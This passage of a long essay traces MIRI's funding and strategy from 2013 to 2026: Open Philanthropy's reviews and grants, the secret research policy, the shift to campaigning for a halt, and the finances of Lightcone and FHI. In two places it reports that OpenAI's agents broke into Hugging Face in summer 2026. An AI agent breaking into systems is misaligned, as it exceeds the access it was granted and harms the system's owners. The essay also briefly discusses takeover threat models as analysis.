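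The two sides also compared the Institute with different organisations. As Karnofsky understood them, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky thought it was enough that AI risk was overwhelmingly important and that the Institute compared well with other groups working on it. Karnofsky thought the Institute should compete with every charity that asks for donations. A donor who cares only about AI can reasonably ignore most of that competition, and Karnofsky suggested the donor-advised fund for such donors.

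### What changed by 2013

Some of the changes Karnofsky wanted were already under way when he published his critique. Willey Labenz had tightened control of the Institute's bank accounts after the theft, and Muehlhauser and Helm had been improving its management since September 2011. By the summer of 2012 Muehlhauser was interviewing bookkeepers to get the accounts ready for an outside audit. The Institute had never published one, and a LessWrong reader reported that a friend studying accounting would never donate to a charity without one. The critique therefore did not cause most of the improvements in management, though it gave the staff a public reason to finish them.

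The Institute made larger changes within a year. It sold the Summit and left rationality training to CFAR, which removed several of the activities that Karnofsky had thought remote from its goal. It also took the name MIRI and put more effort into mathematics. In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, published by Open Philanthropy (2013), the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, Karnofsky asked what each person was working on. Muehlhauser said that the researcher Paul Christiano was developing ideas from a November 2012 workshop about how a system could assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Other staff were organising more workshops, and Yudkowsky planned to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as he could, perhaps on Facebook first.

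MIRI's new work was easier to judge than its old work, because a mathematician with no interest in AI risk could check a proof. But it made the objections to MIRI's plan more pressing. Karnofsky, who later changed his mind about much of this, had predicted that any theory of Friendliness developed before AGI would most likely be irrelevant, and MIRI was now spending more of its donors' money on developing one.

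## Foundation grants and undisclosed research, 2013–2020

MIRI's mathematicians wanted to work out how a machine should reason and make decisions before anyone built one powerful enough to make fatal mistakes. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes this work as "highly reliable agent design", the search for designs that would behave as intended even in situations the programmers had never imagined.

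One problem MIRI worked on was logical uncertainty. Bayes' rule deals with uncertainty about the world, such as whether a patient is sick, but assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The trillionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, so a perfect Bayesian would give each possible digit a probability of either 0 or 1. A real machine that hasn't calculated the digit would do better to give each possibility 10%. MIRI wanted a theory of how to choose such probabilities and revise them while the machine is still calculating.

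Another problem was how a machine could trust a successor more intelligent than itself, since it can't predict exactly what the successor will do. MIRI named this "Vingean reflection", after Vinge. Its researchers also studied how a machine should decide when it faces copies of itself, or someone who can predict its choices.

This research did not involve building an AI. MIRI hoped that a sound theory would prevent whole classes of mistakes, much as thermodynamics helps engineers design safer engines. However, engineers built steam engines before anyone had developed thermodynamics, and they learned a good deal from studying explosions.

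Most of the money still came from individuals. In January 2014 Jed McCaleb, the founder of the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, gave MIRI $500,000 worth of the cryptocurrency XRP, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

### "Superintelligence" and a conference in Puerto Rico

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, began as a chapter on AI that outgrew his planned book on existential risk. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalled skimming the book before its release. He thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, only clearer and more careful, and he would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving an AI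 goals that match human values.

A few months before the book appeared, Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Meia Chita-Tegmark and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. The institute dealt with existential risks, particularly AI. Tallinn credited MIRI with shaping his views on AI, so MIRI can claim some credit for what followed.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Leading AI researchers attended, as did Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. (The *Timeline* lists MIRI as a co-organiser in one place but mentions only the Future of Life Institute in another.) Soares thought the conference was a turning point in how seriously academics took the danger. An open letter followed, which Karnofsky considered too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

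Elon Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, about six times what MIRI spent in 2015. The institute invited researchers to apply for grants, and Open Philanthropy added money. A donor who worried about AI could now support scientists at universities instead of MIRI. Karnofsky wondered whether so much new interest meant the cause no longer needed him.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

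In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described how he had gone from sceptic to advocate of funding work on AI risk. The three issues were the danger from AI, the effective altruism community and the kinds of evidence a good project needs.

He had been asking why so few experts seemed worried about AI, and had assumed they had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to state. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people in the field. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. The reaction to Bostrom's book and reports from Puerto Rico convinced him that the hidden counterarguments didn't exist. By 2016 he thought that no academic field was the authority on AI risk, and that nobody had clearly thought harder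 about it than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

Experts' silence is good evidence against a danger only if they would have spoken up after finding it real. People who have never looked into a question stay silent either way. So Karnofsky had lost a reason to doubt the danger, but this didn't in itself give him a reason to believe in it. He also found the published criticisms of *Superintelligence* unconvincing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had heard that many of the book's points were new to AI researchers, and people rarely have a good answer ready for an argument they have just heard.

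He had also lost confidence in tool AI. No AI researcher he came across used the distinction between tools and agents to dismiss the danger. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for success, might make agents easier to build than tools, and programs trained by deep learning were very hard to inspect. He had previously thought both problems possible but unlikely.

Karnofsky had once seen AI risk as a strange preoccupation of the effective altruists he met, but he now considered it a case of early insight on their part. He had also learned that the main staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford rarely relied on tiny probabilities, and usually argued that the important scenarios had at least a 1% or a 10% chance. He now called effective altruists the closest thing his organisation had to a "peer group".

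Karnofsky's third change concerned feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes, adjust and try again. He had thought a project without them was unlikely to achieve much. Then his staff looked through 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and many seemed to have turned out roughly as their founders had planned, without much feedback. He knew that a list of successes leaves out people who planned just as carefully and failed, but his impression, not based on a count, was that the largest foundations had too many successes for luck to explain.

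He still thought that effective altruists gave too little weight to feedback, and that it was unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaw. He thought people with little time to investigate could sensibly keep giving to GiveWell's top charities, and he rejected the claim that this was irrational for anyone who cared about future generations. He wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind.

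Karnofsky also disclosed that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had argued with him about existential risk and by then worked for him at Open Philanthropy. He considered his social circle a relatively minor influence, and it may have been, though few people can judge that reliably about themselves.

### Five papers under review

Karnofsky now accepted that the danger was real, but the value of a gift to MIRI still depended on its research. In 2016 Beckstead led an Open Philanthropy review of that research, the closest known by any funder up to then. MIRI chose five pieces of work from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly good. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, to show what an additional researcher might contribute.

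| Work | Subject | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | A system that reasons about computations like its own | Impressive; few computer scientists could have done it |
| Kosoy, "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | Logical uncertainty | Very mixed |
| Garrabrant and others, "Inductive Coherence" | Logical uncertainty | Not trivial, but unimpressive |
| Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, "Asymptotic Convergence" | Logical uncertainty | Not trivial, but unimpressive |
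| A result on "logical induction" (unpublished) | Logical uncertainty | No outside review |

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each of the first four papers. It also hired seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the fifth result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research and why it might matter.

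Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, with less confidence, that MIRI's approach had little potential to reduce the danger compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. They judged the papers together to be about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. At its 2015 rate of spending, MIRI would have spent about $2.5 million over the 18 months, though the five papers were only part of its output.

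MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its researchers. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against its research. But a donor who accepts this explanation loses one of the few ways to judge that research.

Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It thought it could have defended any annual figure between that and nothing, and it settled on a single grant of $500,000, with a strong chance of renewal. It gave several reasons for paying that much for research it doubted:

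- Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers.
- MIRI had explained the value alignment problem in detail since 2001, when hardly anyone else was discussing it.
- It might draw more technical people into the field, and its unusual pessimism could help others notice how standard approaches might fail.
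- Some of its staff had begun a new programme on machine learning, which might turn out better.
- Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

Much of this has little to do with the mathematics. Rewarding past work may encourage other people to take up neglected problems, but it doesn't show that the next paper will be useful. MIRI's influence on other researchers wasn't all good. Open Philanthropy believed MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the danger, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI.

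In July 2017 MIRI scaled back its new machine learning programme because two of its researchers had left and another was taking leave. One of the two who left was Jessica Taylor, the only staff member Open Philanthropy had credited with much hands-on experience of machine learning.

### Dewey's estimate

Dewey published his own assessment of agent design the same month. He had often found it hard to get a clear statement of why MIRI thought the work so important, so he wrote one. In his version of the argument, designers will make many mistakes without a satisfying account of how an advanced AI should reason, even a small mistake could be catastrophic, and people may be unable to correct the AI once it is running.

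Dewey agreed that people might lose the chance to intervene and that existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfying. But he put the probability that MIRI's theory would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. He knew of no case where a complete mathematical description of this kind had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. He also thought that good basic science would have attracted more support from AI researchers, though he admitted that philosophers had ignored MIRI's work on decision theory, which he considered very good.

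He was more hopeful about training an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that worked, MIRI's theory would add little. Allowing for this, he estimated about a 10% chance that a mature version of the theory would help significantly.

Even so, Dewey wanted MIRI to continue at about its current size, partly because few other funders would pay for this kind of research. Suppose a rival project has a 40% chance of being useful, but a 90% chance of finding another funder. A donor's money then has only a 4% chance of making the difference. If MIRI's project has a 10% chance of being useful and no other funder, it is the better choice, provided that the two projects would be equally valuable if they worked. But Dewey thought that research that appealed to more AI researchers would be more valuable because it would do more to build up the field.

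Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, replied that he didn't expect an AI to need flawless code or a proof of safety. He was worried about early design choices that look minor and are hard to undo. His example was a 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. He cited Bayes, Turing and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as evidence that basic theory can be useful in practice.

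*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) still counted agent design among the most controversial approaches to AI safety. Dewey's doubt about whether the theory would apply looks justified so far, since companies built the leading models of 2026 by training them on human text and feedback. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face show that this training doesn't guarantee good behaviour. It also differs somewhat from what Dewey proposed, because he wanted people to approve the steps of an AI's reasoning, and much of the companies' training rewards only the result.

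### The grants grow

In September 2016 MIRI released "Logical Induction", the paper describing its confidential result. The paper uses an imaginary market in mathematical statements, where a share pays one dollar if its statement turns out to be provable, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. It gives a method of setting prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices therefore become sensible over time, often long before anyone finds a proof. The method is far too slow for practical use, but it showed that a theory of this kind was possible.

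An outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety gave the paper a very positive review. The review helped persuade Open Philanthropy to increase its support for MIRI sooner than planned, and in October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance, but it now thought MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants to other groups working on AI risk, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

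The more people Open Philanthropy asked before it found an enthusiast, the less one excellent review should count. In MIRI's favour, none of the eight outside reviewers in 2016 had seen this result, so the new review didn't contradict theirs.

MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) called the grant by far the largest contribution MIRI had received. Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. It usually preferred not to provide more than half of an organisation's budget, partly to protect the organisation's independence.

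For the next two grants, a committee of Open Philanthropy's staff and outside advisers set the amounts. Each member voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. If four members wanted to give an organisation $1 million and a fifth wanted to give it $6 million, it would get $2 million. One enthusiastic member could therefore double a grant. Open Philanthropy partly intended this, because it wanted to leave room for individual judgement.

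In February 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $2,112,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) gives the total as $2,652,500, which includes money added that November. In February 2020, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI another $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI (2020) told its supporters that this grant and the remaining 2019 money came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its expected budget. Open Philanthropy usually preferred to provide no more than half of an organisation's budget.

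Most of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) records the foundation's share of the last grant as $6,243,750. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to supply the rest, but Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with him and other funders took his place. MIRI still depended on a very rich couple, as the Singularity Institute had depended on Thiel, but a professional staff now advised the couple and published its reasons.

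Open Philanthropy justified its grants less fully as they grew. In 2016 it expected that renewing its support for MIRI two years later would require a stronger case for MIRI's research or some other new achievement. For the 2019 grant it wrote only that it saw the pros and cons much as before. In *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, Open Philanthropy admitted that it wasn't overseeing these organisations as closely as it would like, and that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations went deeper than they did. Donors who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy had investigated it were relying mainly on the 2016 review, which was unfavourable.

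### The fundraisers shrink

MIRI also continued to ask the public for money, with less and less success after 2017.

| Year | New general grant from Open Philanthropy | Raised in MIRI's public fundraiser | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | $589,248 | 251 |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | Over $2.5 million | Over 300 |
| 2018 | None | $951,817 | 348 |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | $601,120 | Over 259 |
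| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | No formal fundraiser | – |

MIRI's 2017 total was exceptional because cryptocurrency prices had soared. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $763,970 worth of it, which was up to 30% of the total. The following year MIRI had more donors but raised less than half as much, so the fall came from the loss of large gifts. Buterin's gift alone accounts for about half of it. In 2019 the number of donors fell too, by about a quarter, and the total was close to that of 2016.

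The *Timeline* summarises MIRI's own explanation, published in February 2020. Cryptocurrency donations had dropped, and there were fewer chances to have gifts matched. Some donors had combined several years' gifts into one to save tax. Others had stopped earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) to work directly on the problems they cared about. Some thought MIRI needed their money less, and MIRI's decision to keep most of its research private had made it harder to appeal to donors.

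All of these are plausible. Donations would recover on their own if donors had only changed the timing of their gifts, but donors who had lost confidence in the research might not give again.

Donors who thought their money mattered less had some reason to think so. The committee considered how much more money each organisation could use, so a successful MIRI fundraiser might lead it to give less. Small gifts in earlier years may likewise have mainly replaced money that Thiel would otherwise have given. If Open Philanthropy had instead always paid half of MIRI's budget, other people's gifts would in effect have been matched.

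### Research that donors couldn't see

On 22 November 2018, four days before that year's fundraiser opened, Soares announced that MIRI would now keep its research private by default and publish a result only after deciding to. The stated reason was that spreading sensitive work could lead to misuse and other dangers. Staff had told Karnofsky much the same in 2011.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the research private. A better understanding of how machines reason could help someone build a powerful AI as well as a safe one, and nobody can take back a published result. But secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes or building on the work. And if Open Philanthropy's advisers were right that MIRI's mathematics was unlikely to apply to deep learning, publishing it would have done little harm. Secrecy made more sense for the new lines of research MIRI had begun in 2017, which the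 advisers had not reviewed.

MIRI still published some of its research. In the weeks around the announcement it released "Embedded Agency", a series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant about machines that are part of the world they reason about. Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer who had joined that August, said his own work would stay open, and he knew people might judge the rest of MIRI by it.

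Donors could object that the policy left them unable to tell whether MIRI's private research was going well or badly, since MIRI would have had little to show them in either case. They could look at the published work, but they couldn't tell from it whether MIRI was keeping better results private or had none. Otherwise they could only trust the staff, as Karnofsky had warned in 2012.

MIRI could have asked independent experts to read the private work and publish a general verdict. Dewey and Christiano had set a precedent by reviewing the logical induction result while it was still confidential. Such a review would have given donors some evidence of the research's quality without revealing its contents. Instead, Open Philanthropy's support grew from $500,000 in 2016 to an average of almost $3.9 million a year under the 2020 grant, while outsiders could see less of what it paid for. In December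 2020 MIRI told its supporters that some of the research it had begun in 2017 was going more slowly than it had hoped.

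## From research to public campaigning, 2020–2026

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the research he had most hoped for had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He and his colleagues had been looking for a new way to build an AI whose reasoning people could follow and whose goals they could set, without relying on gradient descent. In that method, which is behind today's language models, a computer adjusts billions of numbers in small steps to improve the model's output. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the theory was flawed or the problem was just too hard.

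MIRI deserves credit for admitting that the research had failed, since outsiders couldn't see the work and MIRI could easily have pretended it was going well. But its donors learned little else about the research. MIRI had kept it private in case it helped somebody build a dangerous AI, which is a weaker reason for hiding a method that doesn't work. A detailed account might have saved other researchers from repeating the attempt, though some of the staff still hoped to rescue the theory.

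In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, wrote that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, but still called it "absolutely the right bet". The bet could have been good even though it failed, but a donor would have to know what the staff knew when they made it to judge that, and MIRI was keeping most of its research private.

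MIRI expected to spend a little over $7.4 million in 2020 and had received about $6.4 million, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. It decided to wait until its plans were firmer before asking the public for money. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021, including several million dollars in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, allowed it to wait until 2025.

### Yudkowsky's essays of 2022

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. The date left some readers unsure how literally to take it, but he seriously didn't expect humanity to solve the alignment problem in time. He urged people to improve humanity's odds of survival anyway, and counted each doubling of those odds as one unit of "dignity".

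This unit treats very different gains as equal. Doubling odds of 1:999 raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 0.2%, while doubling odds of 1:3 raises it from 25% to 40%. In a world of 8 billion people, the first doubling saves about 8 million expected lives and the second saves 1.2 billion. So a donor unsure how bad the situation is should favour projects that would help if it is merely bad over those that would help only if it is nearly hopeless.

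In June Yudkowsky set out his reasons in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". He argued that people have to get the first sufficiently powerful AI right, because a mistake would kill everyone who might have learned from it. He wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought nobody knew how to achieve even that.

The essays did bring people into the field. In a late 2024 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that now runs LessWrong, quoted the researcher John Wentworth, who said he wouldn't be surprised if most people who took up AI alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of the first essay. Some had told him they had assumed MIRI was dealing with the problem. This was his impression from occasional conversations, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT during the same period gave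 people another reason to take AI seriously.

### A halt instead of a Friendly AI

In March 2023 Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs in *Time* magazine. The same year, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, became its chief executive, and Soares, executive director since 2015 according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, became president. MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that its new top priority was public communication and policy change. MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop.

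MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone far too slowly. It now thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended research on the most advanced AI. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) described a plan to argue for an "off-switch" that would let governments shut this work down.

This almost reverses the plan of 2000, in which Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible and his supporters were to oppose or evade regulation. Friendly AI required one team to find the right design and finish first, whereas a halt requires every company and country capable of building a superintelligence to refrain until there is a safe way forward. Bill Hibbard had told the Institute in 2003 that safe AI would have to come through politics, and MIRI now agreed with him on that point.

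Vernor Vinge had objected that banning advanced AI only ensures that somebody else builds it first. MIRI's governance researchers have tried to answer him by studying whether inspectors could monitor the computer chips that advanced AI needs. In 2000 Yudkowsky came to think that a small private team with modest resources might build a seed AI, and no treaty could have stopped such a team. The leading models instead turned out to need huge numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to find, so the Institute's task is easier than it would have been if Yudkowsky had been right.

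Better algorithms could undo this advantage. Cunningham and colleagues reported that algorithms were becoming roughly three times as efficient each year. If that continued for five years, a developer could train the same model with about 1/243 of the computing power, and a limit that once covered a few giant data centres would have to cover thousands of smaller ones. This is a good reason for MIRI to want governments to suspend the research as well as the training.

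If AGI could cure diseases, as Ben Goertzel thinks, a halt would also delay those cures. About 55 million people die each year. If a friendly superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, counting only the 8 billion people alive today. MIRI's leaders think the reduction would be many times larger. By this calculation, someone who puts the total risk of extinction from AI at 0.5% should oppose even a one-year halt, however well governments enforced it.

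### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Rob Bensinger of MIRI used the phrase "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" in 2024 while arguing that the United States should not race to build a superintelligence. It became the title of the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

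One of the book's main ideas is that companies grow AI systems rather than craft them. Programmers write the training procedure, but the training produces the behaviour, and nobody fully understands how the finished model works. The Institute had earlier written mostly about the danger of choosing the wrong goal for a machine. Holden Karnofsky objected in 2012 that the makers of an AGI might never write down a goal, and the new argument assumes that they don't. The argument still needs a separate reason to think that the goals a machine picks up in training would be deadly, since people also grow up without anyone writing down their goals.

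The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. MIRI (2025) reported that journalists were often polarised, with some calling it a must-read and others dismissing it. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke and a retired three-star general praised it before publication. Karnofsky had complained that few impressive people endorsed the Institute's views. That complaint would be hard to make now, although someone can recommend a book as important without believing the claim in its title.

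MIRI also reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. MIRI was seeking donations, which gave it a reason to pass on such remarks, and politicians often say polite things to visitors. MIRI thought it was early to assess the book's effect with confidence. It did not expect to profit from the book, which had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

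The new mission is in one respect easier to check than the old one, because outsiders can see whether governments have signed a treaty but could not tell whether MIRI was halfway to a theory of safe AI. It would still be hard to judge progress before a treaty exists, or to work out how much of the credit for one belongs to MIRI. In late 2025 MIRI was hoping to hire somebody to measure which arguments and kinds of communication worked.

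### The appeal of December 2025

MIRI cancelled a fundraiser it had planned for 2024. It had about $16 million, enough for just over two years, because it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well. It told readers that it didn't urgently need money, but that donations would help it learn whether people wanted to fund its new strategy.

A year later, MIRI expected to have $10 million left and to spend about $8 million in 2026. It wanted two years' spending in reserve, so it sought to raise another $6 million. It budgeted $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for running the organisation and $2.3 million for research, mostly on how governments could stop AI development. It kept only a small amount of alignment research.

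The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, offered to match the first $1.6 million and would pay only as much as other donors gave. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) gives the results:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gifts before 25 December | $514,853 |
| Gifts from 25 December onwards | $1,287,584 |
| Match | $1,600,000 |
| Total | $3,402,437 |

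Donors in late December had good reason to take the match seriously. Without the $582,427 they gave on the final day, the appeal would have fallen short and lost about $380,000 of the match. As with the earlier matches, though, the fund might otherwise have given that money to other groups working on AI risk.

About 350 people gave to MIRI's fundraiser. More than half were new donors, but the 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money. Excluding matching funds, donors gave $1.8 million, less than the $2.5 million MIRI raised in 2017, when cryptocurrency prices were soaring. MIRI called the fundraiser its strongest ever, which is true only if the matching funds are included.

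MIRI's appeal raised 57% of its target. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to make up the rest, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. These two donors provided nearly four-fifths of the $16.3 million that MIRI received during and after the appeal. Because the anonymous donor was filling a gap, larger gifts from everyone else in December might only have made that donor's gift smaller.

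One reader of the appeal had asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organisations. The question became harder to answer after January because MIRI said its reserves had roughly tripled. MIRI's latest posts in mid-September 2026 did not include a new appeal, but its 2025 appeal had opened in December, so this doesn't show that it had stopped fundraising. It was giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book. It had also started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and published a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI.

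### LessWrong and its hotel

LessWrong needed money more urgently than MIRI did. Oliver Habryka has run the forum since 2017. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, also works on the public campaign. It built the websites for Yudkowsky and Soares's book and for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about how superintelligence might arrive.

Lightcone's largest commitment is Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley for conferences and research programmes. Lightcone bought the property, a hotel, for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it, because LessWrong's users had often said they needed collaborators and detailed feedback more than new website features. The Center for Applied Rationality, formerly Lightcone's parent organisation, reported the property and its debt on its own tax returns for 2022 to 2024, so donors who wanted to check them had to know to look there.

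In late 2024 Lightcone Infrastructure had about $200,000 in the bank and asked for $3 million. Habryka gave this projection for 2025:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Core staff (six people) | $1.4 million |
| Upkeep of Lighthaven | $1.6 million |
| Mortgage on Lighthaven | $1 million |
| Other software and accounting staff | $330,000 |
| Web hosting and software | $120,000 |
| **Total costs** | **$4.45 million** |
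| Expected income from Lighthaven | $2.55 million |
| **Shortfall** | **$1.9 million** |

Lightcone also owed $1 million in interest deferred from 2024, which brought the gap to $2.9 million. On these figures, Lighthaven would almost cover its own costs, excluding the deferred interest and the core staff's time. The projection was somewhat optimistic, as Lighthaven later needed about $500,000 of the year's funding. Lightcone could not cut its spending as quickly as a charity with only a website, because it had to pay its lender $1 million a year however much donors gave.

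One commenter complained that Lightcone was raising about $2 million a year to run a web forum, which he put at roughly $1,000 for each serious user. Habryka replied that his graphs had been misleading and that about 230,000 people used the site each month, most of them without logging in. That works out at about $9 a year per monthly user. The more relevant figure depends on whether the forum's value comes from its many casual readers or the few people who write for it. Another commenter called LessWrong a clear success but doubted that more money would improve it, then became more optimistic after Habryka explained how the earlier version of the site had declined without active development.

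### The FTX settlement and the lost funders

Lightcone had expanded with encouragement from the charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX collapsed in November 2022, after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, misused customers' money. The people managing the bankruptcy sued Lightcone to recover FTX's gifts. Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, which Habryka described as around half of the gifts. It spent another 15% of the gifts on lawyers, leaving it with roughly a third.

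Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation helped Lightcone pay. In return, Tallinn will give only half of what the fund's advisers recommend for Lightcone until the withheld money reaches $1.29 million. If the advisers recommended $1 million a year, that would take a little over two and a half years.

Another charity returned a larger share. *Habryka's Quick takes* reported that the American arm of Effective Ventures, an effective altruist organisation, had asked a court to approve repaying all $22.5 million it received from FTX in 2022. The two cases may have differed in law, and Lightcone had far less money. But FTX's creditors did not recover the money Lightcone kept, and later critics raised this.

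Good Ventures also stopped funding Lightcone. Habryka said this was because of the possible damage to Moskovitz's reputation, and that most of Open Philanthropy's staff working on AI risk still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. Just over a year later, Moskovitz gave MIRI his $10 million, although Yudkowsky had founded both MIRI and LessWrong. Habryka estimated that only about a sixth of the funding available to Lightcone in 2022 remained.

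Lightcone raised at least $1.6 million in its 2024 appeal. It sought $2 million for the following year and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. In June 2026 the donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, which may not include gifts made elsewhere.

Habryka told donors in 2024 that he thought no organisation had been more cost-effective than his own at reducing existential risk from AI over the previous five years. In the same appeal he wrote that the wider community's harms were probably of "comparable magnitude" to its benefits, and that he wasn't sure which were larger. He also listed people at the leading AI companies whom LessWrong had influenced, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who credited Yudkowsky with his decision to work on AGI.

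These claims are consistent if Lightcone does much more good than the rest of its community. But a donor can't easily fund only the good effects, because the same essay could persuade one reader to study AI safety and another to start an AI company.

### The end of the Oxford institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had willing donors but could not freely use their money. According to FHI, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

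In his history of the institute, Anders Sandberg blamed its closure on slow suffocation by the faculty's bureaucracy. He wrote that it had once taken 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The university said only that it had decided on closure after one of its regular reviews of how best to organise its research. It praised the institute's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work.

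The university's statement doesn't contradict the institute's account, but it doesn't explain the freeze. Without the faculty's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the faculty was obstructing a successful institute or dealing with one that ignored its rules. Habryka had heard about the freeze privately a year or two before the closure. He thought that with the institute gone and MIRI turning to advocacy, there was nowhere left for broad research on humanity's future. He hoped to build a successor gradually at Lighthaven if he could find the money.

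### Autumn 2026

After the AI incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, lawmakers asked for briefings on the danger. They would probably have done so even if MIRI had never published a book. But MIRI had spent two years preparing for such requests and could offer a draft international agreement and staff used to explaining it. Before that summer, Bourgon had already given evidence to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and one of his researchers had spoken to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. Lawmakers can ask for a briefing without agreeing to anything, and no government has adopted the halt that MIRI wants.

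Soares has put the probability of human extinction within ten years at more than 50%. This is his personal estimate, and there is no record of similar events to base it on. A constant risk of about 6.7% a year would add up to 50% over a decade. In 2011, the typical LessWrong reader gave humanity an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without a disaster that killed most people.

If people are still alive in 2036, that will be modest evidence against Soares's 50% estimate. Survival is twice as likely if a sceptic who puts the risk near zero is right, so someone who began by trusting the two equally should end up trusting the sceptic twice as much as Soares. The shift should be smaller if governments have stopped AI development in the meantime, because Soares expects people to survive if nobody builds a superintelligence.

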